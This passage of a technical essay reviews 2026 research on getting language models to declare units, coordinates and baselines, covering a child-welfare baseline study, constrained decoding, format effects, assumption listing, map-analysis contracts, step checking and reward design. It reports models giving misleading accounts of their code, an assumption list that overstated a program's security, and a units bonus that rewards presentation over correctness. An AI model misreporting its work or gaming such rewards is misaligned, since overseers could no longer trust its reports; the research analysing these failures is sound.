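The tests above included few of the models available in late 2026. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested some of those models on a problem where the missing part of the frame is a baseline.

When someone calls a child-welfare hotline about a child, a worker decides whether to investigate. An agency may want a program that predicts how likely another call about the child is within six months if nobody investigates. The agency's records don't directly show this for every child, because families under investigation also received help, such as counseling and home visits, which may have lowered the risk.

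Suppose that in one group of children the risk is 30% without an investigation and 10% with one, and that the agency investigated half of them. The records will show an average of 20%. In a second group, the risk is 25% either way. A program trained on all the records will rank the second group as riskier, although the first group is in more danger without an investigation and would benefit more from one. One solution is to train the program only on children the agency did not investigate.

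Zhang and Coston asked 11 models to write programs for this problem and for two similar ones, predicting patients' healthcare costs without a care program and predicting job seekers' earnings without training. They tested six models in August 2026, including GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. In late September they added GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Each model answered every version of the prompt 30 times for each dataset. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the code without running it, and its grades for the newer models' code agreed with a researcher's in 104 of 105 cases.

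The basic child-welfare prompt described the data, mentioned the help families received, and explained that the predictions would inform future screening decisions. It didn't specify whether "risk" meant risk with or without an investigation. The table shows how often models used a suitable method with this prompt and its equivalents in the other two settings.

| Setting | August models | September models |
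|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% |

Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on employment because the dataset is famous among researchers who study the effects of programs, so their training data may have included discussions of the problem. Fable 5.1 used a suitable method in all 30 employment answers but in only 7 of 30 child welfare answers. Evidently, a model that could choose the right baseline in one field didn't always do so in another.

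The September models did far better when the prompt contained a few more sentences. These explained that an investigation might protect a child and that the program could learn from past decisions but wouldn't have the decision for a new case. With this information, the September models used a suitable method in 448 of 450 answers across the three settings, while the August models did so only a little over half the time. The September models mainly had trouble identifying which quantity the user needed, since they could nearly always calculate it once they had a strong hint.

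The basic prompt stated the purpose of the predictions, and only one reading of the prompt is useful for that purpose. But the prompt arguably left the choice open, which would make predicting the recorded outcome a fair reading too. These failures therefore fall somewhere between a task that never fixed the frame and a model that chose the wrong one. In either case, having the model state its frame could expose the problem.

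The September models used an unsuitable method in 296 of their 450 answers to the basic prompts. In at least 109 of these, they volunteered a warning that the program did not predict outcomes without treatment. Only 5 of the 450 answers were misleading, in that they claimed to have estimated the right quantity but had the wrong code or described it inaccurately. A required declaration would be most useful for the many answers that gave neither a clear warning nor a false assurance.

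The August models were less trustworthy in this respect. When the prompt included more detail about the setting, 8.1% of their answers were misleading, compared with 3.8% for the basic prompt. The extra detail may have helped them describe the right target without always helping them write the right code.

The study also measured how often models did not state what their method assumed. Training only on children who were not investigated works if the records include everything that affected both the workers' decisions and the children's risk. If workers tended to investigate when a caller sounded frightened, and the records don't mention this, the remaining children were probably safer than they appear. The method also requires that some children of every type were not investigated.

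In one version of the prompt, the researchers told models to train only on untreated cases, and almost all of them did. But among the answers with suitable code, only 2.4% from the August models (13 of 534) named at least one of these assumptions, compared with 21.1% from the September models (95 of 450). The September rate was 11.3% for healthcare, 16.0% for employment and 36.0% for child welfare. The child-welfare rate was high largely because of Opus 5.5, which named an assumption in 29 of its 30 answers. The other four models did so in 25 of 120.

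The percentages concern assumptions about the world, so they don't measure how often models omit units, coordinates or baselines. The prompt also dictated the method, which may have made an explanation seem unnecessary. Nobody asked the models to name their assumptions, so the figures reflect only what they volunteered.

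## Ways to make a model declare its frame first

A developer who wants a declaration has to ask for one, and it matters where in the answer the model writes it.

Most language models write one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability of an answer made of tokens s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on is

P(answer | task) = P(s₁ | task) × P(s₂ | task, s₁) × P(s₃ | task, s₁, s₂) × …

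A model generates each token based on the tokens before it. If it begins with "upward is positive", it is more likely to report the cantilever's downward deflection as −0.83 mm than as 0.83 mm. If it writes 0.83 mm first and describes its convention afterwards, the description can't change the number. The model might correctly add "downward is positive", but it might instead copy "upward is positive" from the task, so that the answer appears to follow the instructions even though its sign is wrong.

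A model that states its frame first is more likely to use that frame in its answer, but this isn't guaranteed. At least one physicist has reported that models drop conventions they were given in writing. Many recent models also reason at length before their visible answer, so a frame stated at the top of that answer may only report a choice made earlier.

Developers can get the frame stated first in several ways, which differ in who chooses it and in what they guarantee.

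| Method | Who chooses the frame | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | The model | Nothing |
| Required schema | The model, from the options allowed | Every field has a permitted value |
| Frame fixed by the overseer | The overseer | The declared frame is the one the overseer chose |
| Frame shared across a project | The user or the software, once | Every later step receives the same statement |

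### Prompt instructions and schemas

A prompt instruction can be one sentence, such as "Before calculating, state your units, origin, axis directions, sign conventions and baseline." It works with any model and takes almost no effort to add, but the model may skip an item or phrase it in a way that a program can't read.

A schema is a machine-readable list of fields and the values each may take, usually written for JSON, a common text format for data. *ExtractBench* (2026) explains that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all let developers submit a schema, which the provider compiles into a grammar. The grammar determines which tokens may come next, and constrained decoding enforces it at every step:

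1. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token.
2. The decoder sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total, Z, so that they add up to 1.
4. It picks the next token from those that remain.

Suppose the model has reached a field for the unit of length, where the schema allows "m" and "mm". It gives "m" a probability of 50%, "mm" 20% and "meters" 30%. The decoder blocks "meters", which leaves a total probability Z of 0.7. Dividing by Z raises "m" to 71% and "mm" to 29%.

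Constrained decoding guarantees a permitted value, but not a true one. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, call the procedure myopic because it blocks only tokens that would break the grammar immediately. Suppose a schema for force allows "kN" and "kip", an American unit of 1,000 pounds-force, and the model starts to write "kilonewtons". If it writes one letter at a time, the decoder accepts "k" and then "i", because "kip" begins that way, and then blocks everything except "p". The declared unit is now 4.45 times larger than the one the model was using. Real tokens are often longer than a letter, so whether this error occurs depends on how the model splits the word. Listing the permitted values in the prompt makes such errors less likely. Lee and colleagues didn't test constrained decoding without format guidance in the prompt, because it produced incoherent output.

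Providers support only part of the schema language, and their models can fail on very large schemas. *ExtractBench* includes a 369-field schema for company financial filings, and no model produced valid output for it. A declaration of units, coordinates and baselines needs perhaps only a dozen fields.

### A schema for the beam

A schema for the cantilever calculation could look like this, with vertical bars separating the permitted values:

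```
length_unit:      "m" | "mm" | "in" | "other"
force_unit:       "N" | "kN" | "lbf" | "other"
deflection_unit:  "mm" | "in" | "other"
origin:           "clamped end" | "free end" | "other"
x_axis:           "toward free end" | "toward clamped end"
z_axis:           "up" | "down"
load_sign:        "down is positive" | "up is positive"
baseline:         "unbent beam" | "beam under its own weight" | "other"
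notes:            text
working:          text
free_end:         three numbers
load:             number
deflection:       number, measured along z
```

The baseline field is needed because a beam sags under its own weight before anyone loads it. If this one weighs 16 kg per meter, its free end sags by 0.20 mm. The 500 N load moves the end down another 0.83 mm, so the deflection is 0.83 mm measured from the sagging position or 1.03 mm measured from the unbent shape.

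Suppose the model declares that the origin is at the clamped end, x points toward the free end, z points up, loads are positive downward, and the baseline is the beam under its own weight. It should then report a free end at (2, 0, 0), a load of 500 and a deflection of −0.83. A program could test most of these fields:

| Field | Possible test | What the test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Compare them with the task and check the dimensions of the formula | A value in one unit labeled as another |
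| Origin and x axis | Check that the free end is at x = 2 m | Coordinates copied from the task that the calculation never used |
| z axis and load sign | Convert both to one direction and check that the end moves the way the load pushes | Load and deflection both reversed |
| Baseline | Run the model's code with no load and check that it returns 0, not −0.20 mm | A baseline that doesn't suit the user |

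The "other" options matter because a model that has to choose from a list will choose something, even if the right answer isn't there. With "other" and the notes field, it can record that the task used tonnes-force, or that nobody specified a baseline.

*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) treats the name of a required field as a place for instructions, in addition to the prompt, because the decoder makes the model write that name before the value. "Load_sign" is therefore a better name than "convention", which could refer to any convention.

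### What required formats do to answer quality

Requiring a declaration in a set format can make the rest of the answer worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) drew attention to this problem by comparing three ways of getting a formatted answer: a mode that enforces JSON, a format instruction in the prompt, and an ordinary answer that a model then converts. Strict formats tended to lower scores on reasoning tasks but could help with classification, where they prevented answers outside the list of allowed answers. Converting an ordinary answer gave nearly the same scores as leaving it unformatted.

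dottxt, a company that develops constrained-decoding software, published a reply in the same year. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, summarize its objection as one of unfair comparison between the constrained and unconstrained settings. If two conditions differ in their prompts as well as in their decoders, a lower score doesn't show which difference caused it.

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it by running the same prompt with and without constrained decoding. They tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles in four formats. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, while blocking tokens accounted for 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it when the prompt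 asked for the format without constrained decoding.

Newer commercial models mostly avoided the loss. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored 1 to 3 points higher on average when the prompt requested a format. Enforcing a format could still reduce accuracy sharply. GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics rose by 2 points with enforced JSON but fell by 59 with enforced XML, another text format for data.

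Nguyen and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect no harm from blocking tokens. Suppose the model has finished reasoning and would write the correct answer, Y*, with probability P(Y*). Constrained decoding divides by Z at each step, so the probability becomes

P(Y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

No Z is greater than 1, so dividing by Z can't lower P(Y*). If the correct answer had a probability of 60% and the decoder blocked invalid tokens with a total probability of 10% at one step, the answer's probability would rise to 60%/0.9, or about 67%.

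The proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer, which is another reason to include "other". It also assumes that the prompt and the reasoning stay the same. If the model has to reason inside the schema, the constraint can change the reasoning, and the proof no longer applies. Nor does it apply to a frame declared before the calculation, since the purpose of declaring it early is to change what follows.

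Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models and found that constrained decoding matched or beat free decoding when both used the same prompt and expected format. One task was to join the last letters of several names. With the reasoning text held the same, constraining the form and content of the final answer raised accuracy on this task from 60.7% to 66.1% for Qwen3 1.7B and from 86.8% to 89.9% for Qwen3.5 9B.

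Nguyen and colleagues disagree with Lee and colleagues partly because the two groups scored answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues counted a correct answer as wrong if a program couldn't extract it in the required format, so preventing format errors raised the score. Lee and colleagues searched badly formatted replies for the answer and gave credit when they found it. Strict scoring suits a declaration that a program has to read, but lenient scoring better shows whether the calculation itself gets worse.

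A third set of measurements, in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), points the other way. Asking for JSON changed the accuracy of three open-weight models by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. An even worse early result for Qwen came from a length limit that had cut its reasoning short. Since the loss varies so much between models, a developer should compare accuracy with and without the schema on the model they intend to use.

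These experiments measured accuracy on mathematics, science and logic questions. They suggest that a short JSON declaration reduces a recent commercial model's accuracy little, if at all. They didn't measure frame errors, so they don't show how many the declaration prevents.

### Leaving room to reason

Much of the harm seems to come from making a model fill in fields before it has worked out what to put in them. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on hard mathematics problems. It got 51% right when it had to write valid JSON but was given no schema, which was not significantly worse than when it reasoned freely. With a long schema in the prompt, it got 34%. When it had to reply by calling a function, it wrote only the function's inputs, without reasoning first, and got 10%.

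*The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes how this affects small models. A model may need to write down partial sums and intermediate decisions, but a rigid schema makes it fit them into fields designed for software. The model can then give a wrong answer in a valid format, and a program that checks only the format will accept it.

The order of the fields can have the same effect. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) attributes part of the loss under strict formats to answer fields that come before the reasoning. It also reports that a template that guided a model through a problem in stages worked well alone but less well inside a longer prompt that told the model to give its conclusion first.

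This is a problem for the proposal because choosing a frame can take thought. In the child-welfare task, a model had to consider what the predictions were for before it could identify the right baseline, which was risk without an investigation. If a schema's first field is "baseline", the model might fill it in hastily, and that answer would shape everything after it. The model should instead reason freely about the task, then declare its frame, then calculate, and then report the results. Developers can arrange this by letting the model think before the schema applies, or by asking for the declaration in a separate step. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning freely first and formatting afterwards recovered most of the lost accuracy.

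The argument about order is weaker for diffusion language models, which can fill in later parts of an answer before earlier ones. *DConstrain* (2026) tested two of them on 2,495 function-calling problems. Allowing the fields in any order, rather than the schema's order, raised accuracy from 72.7% to 81.6% for LLaDA2.2 and from 37.3% to 81.6% for DiffusionGemma. Every output was valid in both conditions. Forcing such a model to put its frame at the top could therefore make it less accurate, and the frame's position in the finished text wouldn't show that the model had generated it first.

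### Listing assumptions after the code exists

Another approach is to let the model write the artifact and then list the choices it contains. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) does this for short programs. Wu defines an implicit assumption as something that the prompt didn't state, that the code acts on, and that could reasonably have been different in a way that changes the program's behavior. For example, a prompt might ask for two numbers in a list that add up to a target without specifying whether the program should return the numbers or their positions.

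Wu collected 180 programming tasks with incomplete prompts. The programs averaged about 11 lines. GPT-4o compiled the reference list of 676 assumptions, or 3.8 per task. That average counts the choices GPT-4o noticed, and the actual number may differ. Two developers, one of them Wu, checked the entries for 30 tasks and kept 109 of 111.

AssumptionMiner gives a model the prompt and the code, asks it to reason about which decisions the prompt didn't require, and then asks for a structured record of each one. In an early test on the 30 tasks, this had an F1 score of 0.59, compared with 0.41 for simply asking for a list. F1 combines the share of reference assumptions the system found with the share of its entries that matched the reference, and a perfect score is 1.

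The best combination of open-weight models scored 0.816 on all 180 tasks, but this score treats two assumptions as a match if they belong to the same broad category, such as error handling. For example, the system gets credit for "assumes there is only one pair" when the reference is "returns an empty list when no pair exists". When the two also had to describe the same decision, the score fell to 0.66. This figure is approximate because a program judged whether descriptions matched by comparing numerical representations of their meaning, and its judgments agreed with human ones on 24 of 30 sample pairs.

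Some entries described things that the code didn't do. In one case, the system reported that login tokens expired after an hour, but the program had no expiry rule, so an overseer who trusted the list would have thought the program was more secure than it was.

Wu presents the list as part of generating the code. However, the published algorithm takes finished code as its input, and Wu writes in the discussion of related work that the system "operates post-generation". The study therefore doesn't test whether stating assumptions first leads to better code. It also doesn't measure frame errors, because none of its six categories, which cover matters such as input validation, data formats and security, is specifically about units, coordinates or baselines.

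AssumptionMiner's results on revision suggest a reason to declare the frame early. When a developer changes one assumption, AssumptionMiner rewrites only the code that depends on it. This changed about 24% of the text on average, while regenerating the whole program changed 55%. However, only 83% of the revised programs compiled, compared with all of the regenerated ones. Most failures occurred because changing one decision broke code that depended on another. A change of length unit or axis direction can affect nearly every line of a calculation, so it's likely to be hard to repair this way.

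### A frame fixed by the overseer

If the overseer already knows which frame the task needs, the model doesn't have to choose one. *Robo Harness* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model controls robots by writing code. In one of its toolsets, every position is relative to the robot's camera view, with x forward, y left and z up, whether the robot is a humanoid or a pair of tabletop arms. The model marks a point on the camera image, and the software tracks it and returns its coordinates in this frame. The tools that adjust the robot's arms use the same frame, so the model can compare the position of a cup with a movement of the gripper without converting either.

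With this toolset, GPT-6 Astra averaged 45.7% on 100 simulated household tasks. That score reflects the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the shared frame helped.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Allocentric Perceiver*, come closer to measuring the effect of an explicit frame. Their system answers questions about photographs from the viewpoint of something in the picture, such as whether a bag is on a man's left or right. It works in several steps:

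1. Software finds the relevant objects and estimates their positions in three dimensions.
2. It puts the origin at the reference object, here the man.
3. It works out which way he is facing, and from that his right, to get a complete set of axes.
4. It converts every position to the new frame by subtracting the origin and measuring along the new axes.
5. The prompt states the frame (x is right, y is down, z is forward) and gives the converted coordinates. The model then answers without seeing the photograph.

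Suppose the man is 4 m in front of the camera and facing it, and the bag is 1 m to the left of him in the picture. In the camera's frame, with the same axis names, he is at (0, 0, 4) and the bag is at (−1, 0, 4). Subtracting his position from the bag's gives (−1, 0, 0). Because he faces the camera, his right is the camera's left, so in his frame the bag is at (1, 0, 0), where positive x means it is on his right.

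The table shows average accuracy before and after Wang and colleagues added the system to four models. Random guessing would score about 34% on the object-centered questions and 35% on the camera-view ones.

| Model | Object-centered questions | Camera-view questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 32.9% → 41.3% | 52.3% → 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 35.9% → 46.7% | 54.6% → 61.7% |
| InternVL2.5 38B | 39.6% → 50.3% | 58.9% → 63.2% |
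| GPT-4o | 39.8% → 50.8% | 52.3% → 60.6% |

Not all of the improvement came from stating the frame. For camera-view questions, the software supplied the same kind of measurements but kept the camera's frame, and accuracy still rose by 2 to 8 points. Every model gained more on object-centered questions, by 8 to 11 points, so changing the frame probably helped too. But software converted the coordinates, and the models only had to read them. The experiment therefore supports calculating a frame and giving it to the model, which is different from asking the model to declare one and convert the numbers itself.

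Fixed frames can also conflict when someone combines two systems. Qu and colleagues' axes differ from Wang and colleagues' in the same way that ROS axes differ from ORB-SLAM2's, so a program that passed coordinates between Qu's system and Wang's would still need each to declare its frame.

### A frame shared across a long project

A long project may involve many separate requests to a model, or several models working in turn, and each could use different conventions. Physical Superintelligence's *Get Physics Done (GPD)* is open-source software that adds a research workflow to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It first asks the user about the problem's scope, the assumptions, the notation and how to verify the results. It then locks conventions for up to 18 physics fields, so that choices such as signs stay the same as the work accumulates. A later stage checks dimensions, symmetries,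 conservation laws and limiting cases, which are simple situations where physicists already know the answer. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written by one of GPD's developers, also lists keeping notation consistent between phases among the software's functions.

MTF, a separate project that uses GPD to help find and fit physical models, provides an example of locking. According to its documentation, *GPD Physics Verification*, the software looks up the usual conventions for each relevant field of physics once, including the metric signature and the form of the Fourier transform. It stores them and includes them in the prompt of every later agent. Before running an agent's fitting code, it checks the code against the stored conventions. If the check fails, the agent is shown what was wrong and gets one more try.

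When every prompt repeats the conventions, an agent doesn't have to find them in a long history or infer them from earlier equations. Two agents can also combine their results without first working out whether they use the same sign conventions. These points describe how the software operates and don't measure how many errors it prevents.

Locking also spreads a bad choice. MTF starts with a field's usual conventions, which may not suit a particular task. If a user wants to compare results with a paper that uses the opposite metric signature, every agent could follow the stored convention and pass every check against it, but the signs would still be wrong for the comparison. GPD's opening questions let the user prevent this if they know which conventions the paper used.

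## Checking the artifact against the declared frame

Comparing code with a stored list of conventions, as MTF does, helps only if a program can work out which conventions the code uses. Some parts of a frame leave clear traces in an artifact, such as a line of code that converts coordinates, but others leave almost none. For example, a bare 0.83 could be in any unit. Premise 4 requires a program to compare a stated frame with an artifact, and how far it can do so therefore depends on the artifact. The largest test of this so far used programs that analyze maps.

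### Contracts for map analysis

Xiao, Xiao and Zhang (2026), in *GeoContra*, describe a system that gives a language model a map-analysis task and checks the Python program it writes against a contract. The contract contains:

- the question in plain English, such as how many bus stops are near each school
- each dataset's location, type of geometry, coordinate system, field names and number of rows
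- the output file and the columns it must have
- rules for the analysis, such as one output row per school, no negative counts, or travel times in minutes
- operations the program should use and shortcuts it must avoid, such as measuring a straight line when the question is about walking distance

Two of these entries concern coordinates. The dataset's description gives the data's initial coordinate frame, and a rule can require the data to be in projected coordinates, which flatten the Earth's surface onto a plane, before the program measures anything.

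Three sets of checks then compare the program with the contract:

1. The static check reads the code without running it. It looks for distances, areas or buffers that the program calculates before converting to projected coordinates or allowing for the Earth's curvature. It also looks for forbidden shortcuts, field names that don't exist, and reversed relations, such as asking which areas lie inside a point.
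2. The runtime check runs the program and opens its output. The file must have the right columns and rows, no duplicate identifiers, no negative counts, distances or times, and no ratios outside the range from 0 to 1.
3. The semantic check looks for the kind of operation the task needs. If the task is to count features in buffers, the program must create buffers and add up a count for each original feature.

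If the program fails any check, the system sends it back to the model with a list of violations. Each entry gives the line of code or error message and a suggested fix. This repeats until the program runs without violations or the model runs out of attempts.

### A buffer in degrees

Suppose a model is asked to count the bus stops within 500 m of each school in Cambridge, Massachusetts, using data in degrees. It converts 500 m to 0.0045° of latitude and uses that as the radius. Like the well buffer described earlier, the resulting search area is too narrow, reaching only 370 m east and west. It covers 26% less ground than it should and will probably miss some bus stops.

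| Check | What it finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Static | A buffer with no earlier conversion to projected coordinates | Fails |
| Runtime | A readable file with one row per school and no negative counts | Passes |
| Semantic | A buffer and a count for each school | Passes |

Only the static check finds the mistake, and only the static check would find a much worse one. If the model wrote a radius of 500 without converting the data, each buffer would extend 500 degrees from its school, and every school would get a count of all the bus stops in the dataset, which a test for negative counts wouldn't catch.

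The system would then point the model to the faulty line and suggest converting the coordinates first. The model might convert both datasets to the Massachusetts state grid in meters, change the radius to 500, and pass the check.

If the static check looks only for a conversion, as its published outline suggests, it will also accept a conversion to the wrong coordinate system. The state grid has a version in feet, where a radius of 500 is 152 m. Web Mercator, a projection in meters, stretches distances by 35% at this latitude, so a radius of 500 is 370 m on the ground. Measuring one buffer's area on the ground would catch both errors, because a circle with a radius of 500 m covers 0.79 km², compared with 0.43 km² for the Web Mercator buffer and 0.07 km² for the one in feet.

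### What the gains measure

Xiao and colleagues generated 7,079 tasks of nine kinds from OpenStreetMap data for 15 areas in and around Boston. About 42% of the tasks involved counting features in buffers. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5 attempted every task twice, first with the question, the data descriptions and the required output, and then also with the contract's rules and the chance to repair their programs. Another 11 open-weight models attempted 300 tasks in the same two ways. A program counted as spatially correct if it ran and passed every check.

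| Model | Programs that ran | Spatially correct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 90.9% → 98.2% | 47.6% → 77.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 94.7% → 97.6% | 57.7% → 81.5% |
| Average of 11 open models | 33.3% → 61.7% | 18.3% → 44.9% |

Without the contract, nearly half of the DeepSeek programs that ran broke at least one rule. A user who saw only that a program had finished would have had no warning. One reported negative travel times to hospitals. Another was supposed to find footpaths that crossed the land around rivers and ponds, but it never compared the positions of the footpaths and that land.

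The open models gained an average of 26.6 percentage points, partly because more of their programs ran. Qwen2.5-32B rose from 0.3% to 43.0%, mainly because the share of its programs that ran rose from 1% to 61%. Among the open models' programs that ran, the share that passed every check also rose, from 55% to 73%.

These results are good evidence that a program can compare a written frame with code thousands of times without human help. They are weaker evidence about declarations by models, because the researchers' software wrote the contracts when it generated the tasks. The checks compared each program with this required frame rather than one declared by a model. A contract that the model wrote for itself might repeat the mistakes in its code.

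The experiment also doesn't measure the benefit of telling a model which coordinates the data use. The simpler prompt's descriptions already included the coordinate system, so both groups had that information. Xiao and colleagues report how many violations each set of checks found, but not how many concerned coordinates.

The second attempt added the contract's rules and the repair loop together, so the scores don't separate their effects. The averages suggest, though, that stating the requirements before the model wrote any code helped more than sending the code back for repair. DeepSeek used 0.53 repair rounds per task, and 22.5% of its tasks still failed at the end. At least one task went through two rounds, and if every failed task did, the failures account for 0.45 rounds per task. The remaining 0.08 could have fixed at most 8% of tasks, so about 70% must have passed on the first try,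 compared with 47.6% without the rules. This estimate is rough because the system can stop early on some tasks.

The main weakness is that the same checks guided the repairs and decided the scores. A repaired program that used Web Mercator could count as correct. A program from the simpler prompt could break a rule the model had never seen and still produce the right counts, perhaps by converting the coordinates in a way the static check didn't recognize. The 30-point gain therefore shows that more programs followed the contract, not that 30% more of the maps were right. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare every output with a reference solution. Doing so for even a few hundred tasks would show how closely passing the checks corresponds to producing a correct map.

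### Reasoning steps as records

A program can also check a calculation while the model is still working on it. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Before the reward model scores a step, an ordinary program checks everything it can mechanically.

For this to work, the model has to write each step as a structured record. Suppose the problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 3 m/s. The record names an operation (calculate kinetic energy), its inputs (the mass and the speed) and its result (9 joules). The program then tests whether:

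- the record follows the required format
- each input refers to a value from the problem or an earlier step
- carrying out the operation gives the stated number, to within one part in 100,000
- the result has the stated units, treating a joule as the same as a kg·m²/s²

The system keeps several partial solutions at once and generates four possible next steps for each. It discards steps that fail a test, and the reward model ranks the rest.

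Zi and colleagues write that these tests guarantee valid execution for the operations they cover, but that this "does not strictly guarantee scientific correctness". In their example, the model calculates the object's momentum, 6 kg·m/s, instead of its kinetic energy. The record passes every test because 6 kg·m/s is the correct momentum.

Declaring the target would expose this mistake, because a momentum doesn't have the units of an energy. But it wouldn't help if the model used an object's initial speed where it needed the final speed, since both are in meters per second. The reward model is meant to catch such errors. Zi and colleagues trained it on 140,000 correct steps and 140,000 wrong ones that pass all the mechanical tests. They made the wrong steps by substituting an unsuitable formula or a different variable with the same units, then recalculating the result.

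On six mathematics benchmarks, the reward model alone chose the right answer 47.8% of the time on average, about the same as taking the most common of eight answers (48.1%). Adding the mechanical tests raised the average to 51.5%. On 100 longer problems, the system with structured records produced a wrong answer without any error message 5% of the time, compared with 21% for a model that wrote ordinary Python code.

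Having the model write its steps as records made almost no difference by itself. Adding the program that checked the records then raised the score on one set of mathematics problems by 4.3 points. This is the most useful result for the proposal because the records seem to have helped only once the program compared them with the calculation.

Most of these problems had no physical units, so the improvement probably came from catching bad arithmetic. On physics and chemistry problems, adding the mechanical tests raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 points, but Zi and colleagues didn't separate the effect of checking units from that of checking numbers.

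The tests also depend on the starting values, which a separate language model extracts from the question along with their units. It got all of them right in 95.2% of validation cases. If it recorded 5 km as 5 m, every later step could be consistent with that value and still wrong. The program also couldn't check about 4% of the operations in algebra and calculus problems and 38.5% of those in geometry problems. The reward model has to judge those operations without the program's help.

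### Rewards for stating units

Developers can also use checks like these in training. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same problem several times and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A developer who wants a model to state its units might add a bonus to the score of each attempt that does so.

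*Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) compares a reward that includes a bonus of this kind with the plain right-or-wrong reward that Yang recommends. In both versions, a correct answer earns 1 point. The version with bonuses adds 0.1 for clearly marking a final answer, 0.15 for units and 0.2 for a readable fraction in the working. It subtracts 0.25 for violating a conservation law and caps the total at 1. The model earns the units bonus if the scoring program finds at least one unit and recognizes every unit it finds. The units don't have to be right, so a force given in joules earns the same units bonus as one given in newtons.

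Yang illustrates the effect with eight attempts at a problem whose answer is 19.6 N:

| Attempt | Units | Fraction | Plain reward | Reward with bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 (four attempts) | Some | Some | 1 | 1 |
| 42.0 | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0.45 |
| 42.0 | No | Yes | 0 | 0.30 |
| 19.8 | Yes | No | 0 | 0.25 |
| No final answer | No | No | 0 | 0 |

Because of the cap, a correct answer normally scores 1 point with or without units, so the bonus goes almost entirely to wrong answers and gives the model little reason to add units to right ones. It also ranks the wrong answers badly, since 42.0 with units and a fraction scores higher than 19.8, which is off by only 1%.

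The average score for the eight attempts is 0.625, so training would still make the 42.0 less likely. But if the model had made only the four wrong attempts, the average would be 0.25, and training would make the best-presented 42.0 more likely. With the plain reward, all four would score zero and training would favor none of them. A bonus can therefore produce empty compliance, in which the model learns to write units that a program recognizes without learning which units are correct.

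Yang trained the same model with each reward for the same number of steps and compared the results on four sets of problems:

| Benchmark | Before training | Plain reward | Reward with bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0% | 25.6% | 19.2% |
| OlympiadBench-Physics | 39.3% | 45.4% | 40.5% |
| PhysReason | 23.9% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| PhysUniBench | 35.3% | 37.0% | 37.7% |

The plain reward did better on three of the four, but this is weak evidence against the units bonus. Yang changed all the bonuses together without testing the units bonus separately, and the table compares single training runs. Two more runs with the plain reward scored about 43% on PhysReason, 11 points above the run in the table, so chance alone can produce a difference larger than the table's 9-point gap on PhysReason.

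The results also depend on the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers for the table. When Yang had a more lenient model, Qwen3-32B, grade them again, the model trained with bonuses came out slightly ahead on both PhysReason and PhysUniBench. Yang suggests that the lenient grader accepted well-presented answers that were almost correct. If so, the bonuses made the model's answers more convincing but not more correct.

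The plain reward doesn't seem to check units either. As Yang describes the scoring, the program keeps only the leading number of a numerical answer and accepts it if it is within 1% of the right one. If the right answer were 19.6 N, an answer of 19.6 kN would count as correct, although it is a thousand times too large.

In *SymbolicLM*, Yao, Hua and colleagues (2026) train a model to find formulas that fit data. Each task states the dimensions of the inputs and of the result. A program applies the rules for adding and multiplying dimensions to the model's formula. If the formula breaks a rule or its result has the wrong dimension, the whole reward is zero. Otherwise, the reward depends on how well the formula fits the data and how closely it resembles the correct one.

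For example, the period of a small pendulum swing is 2π√(L/g), where L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula L/g would score zero because it has the dimension of time squared, not time. The formula √(L/g) has the right dimension, but it would lose the points for fitting the data because its values are too small by a factor of 2π. The reward multiplies the dimensional check by the other scores instead of adding a bonus for it, so the model can't earn anything just by getting the dimensions right.

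Reinforcement learning with this reward raised accuracy on the researchers' own benchmark from 43.8% to 46.5%. The researchers didn't test the same reward without the dimensional check, so we can't tell how much of the gain, if any, came from the check. In a separate comparison, a model trained with the variables' names and dimensions got 43.8% right, and one trained without them got 43.0%, so including the dimensions didn't help much.

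### What a reward for agreement would need

Yang's bonus rewards a model for including units, and Yao and colleagues' check compares a formula with dimensions that the task supplies. To reward agreement between a model's own declared frame and its artifact, a program could convert the reference answer to that frame before comparing it with the model's answer.

For the cantilever whose end moves down by 0.83 mm, the program should check for −0.83 if the model declares millimeters with up as positive, and for 0.033 if it declares inches with down as positive. An answer of 0.83 labeled "millimeters, up is positive" would fail. A recognizable unit would get no credit unless the number was correct in that unit.

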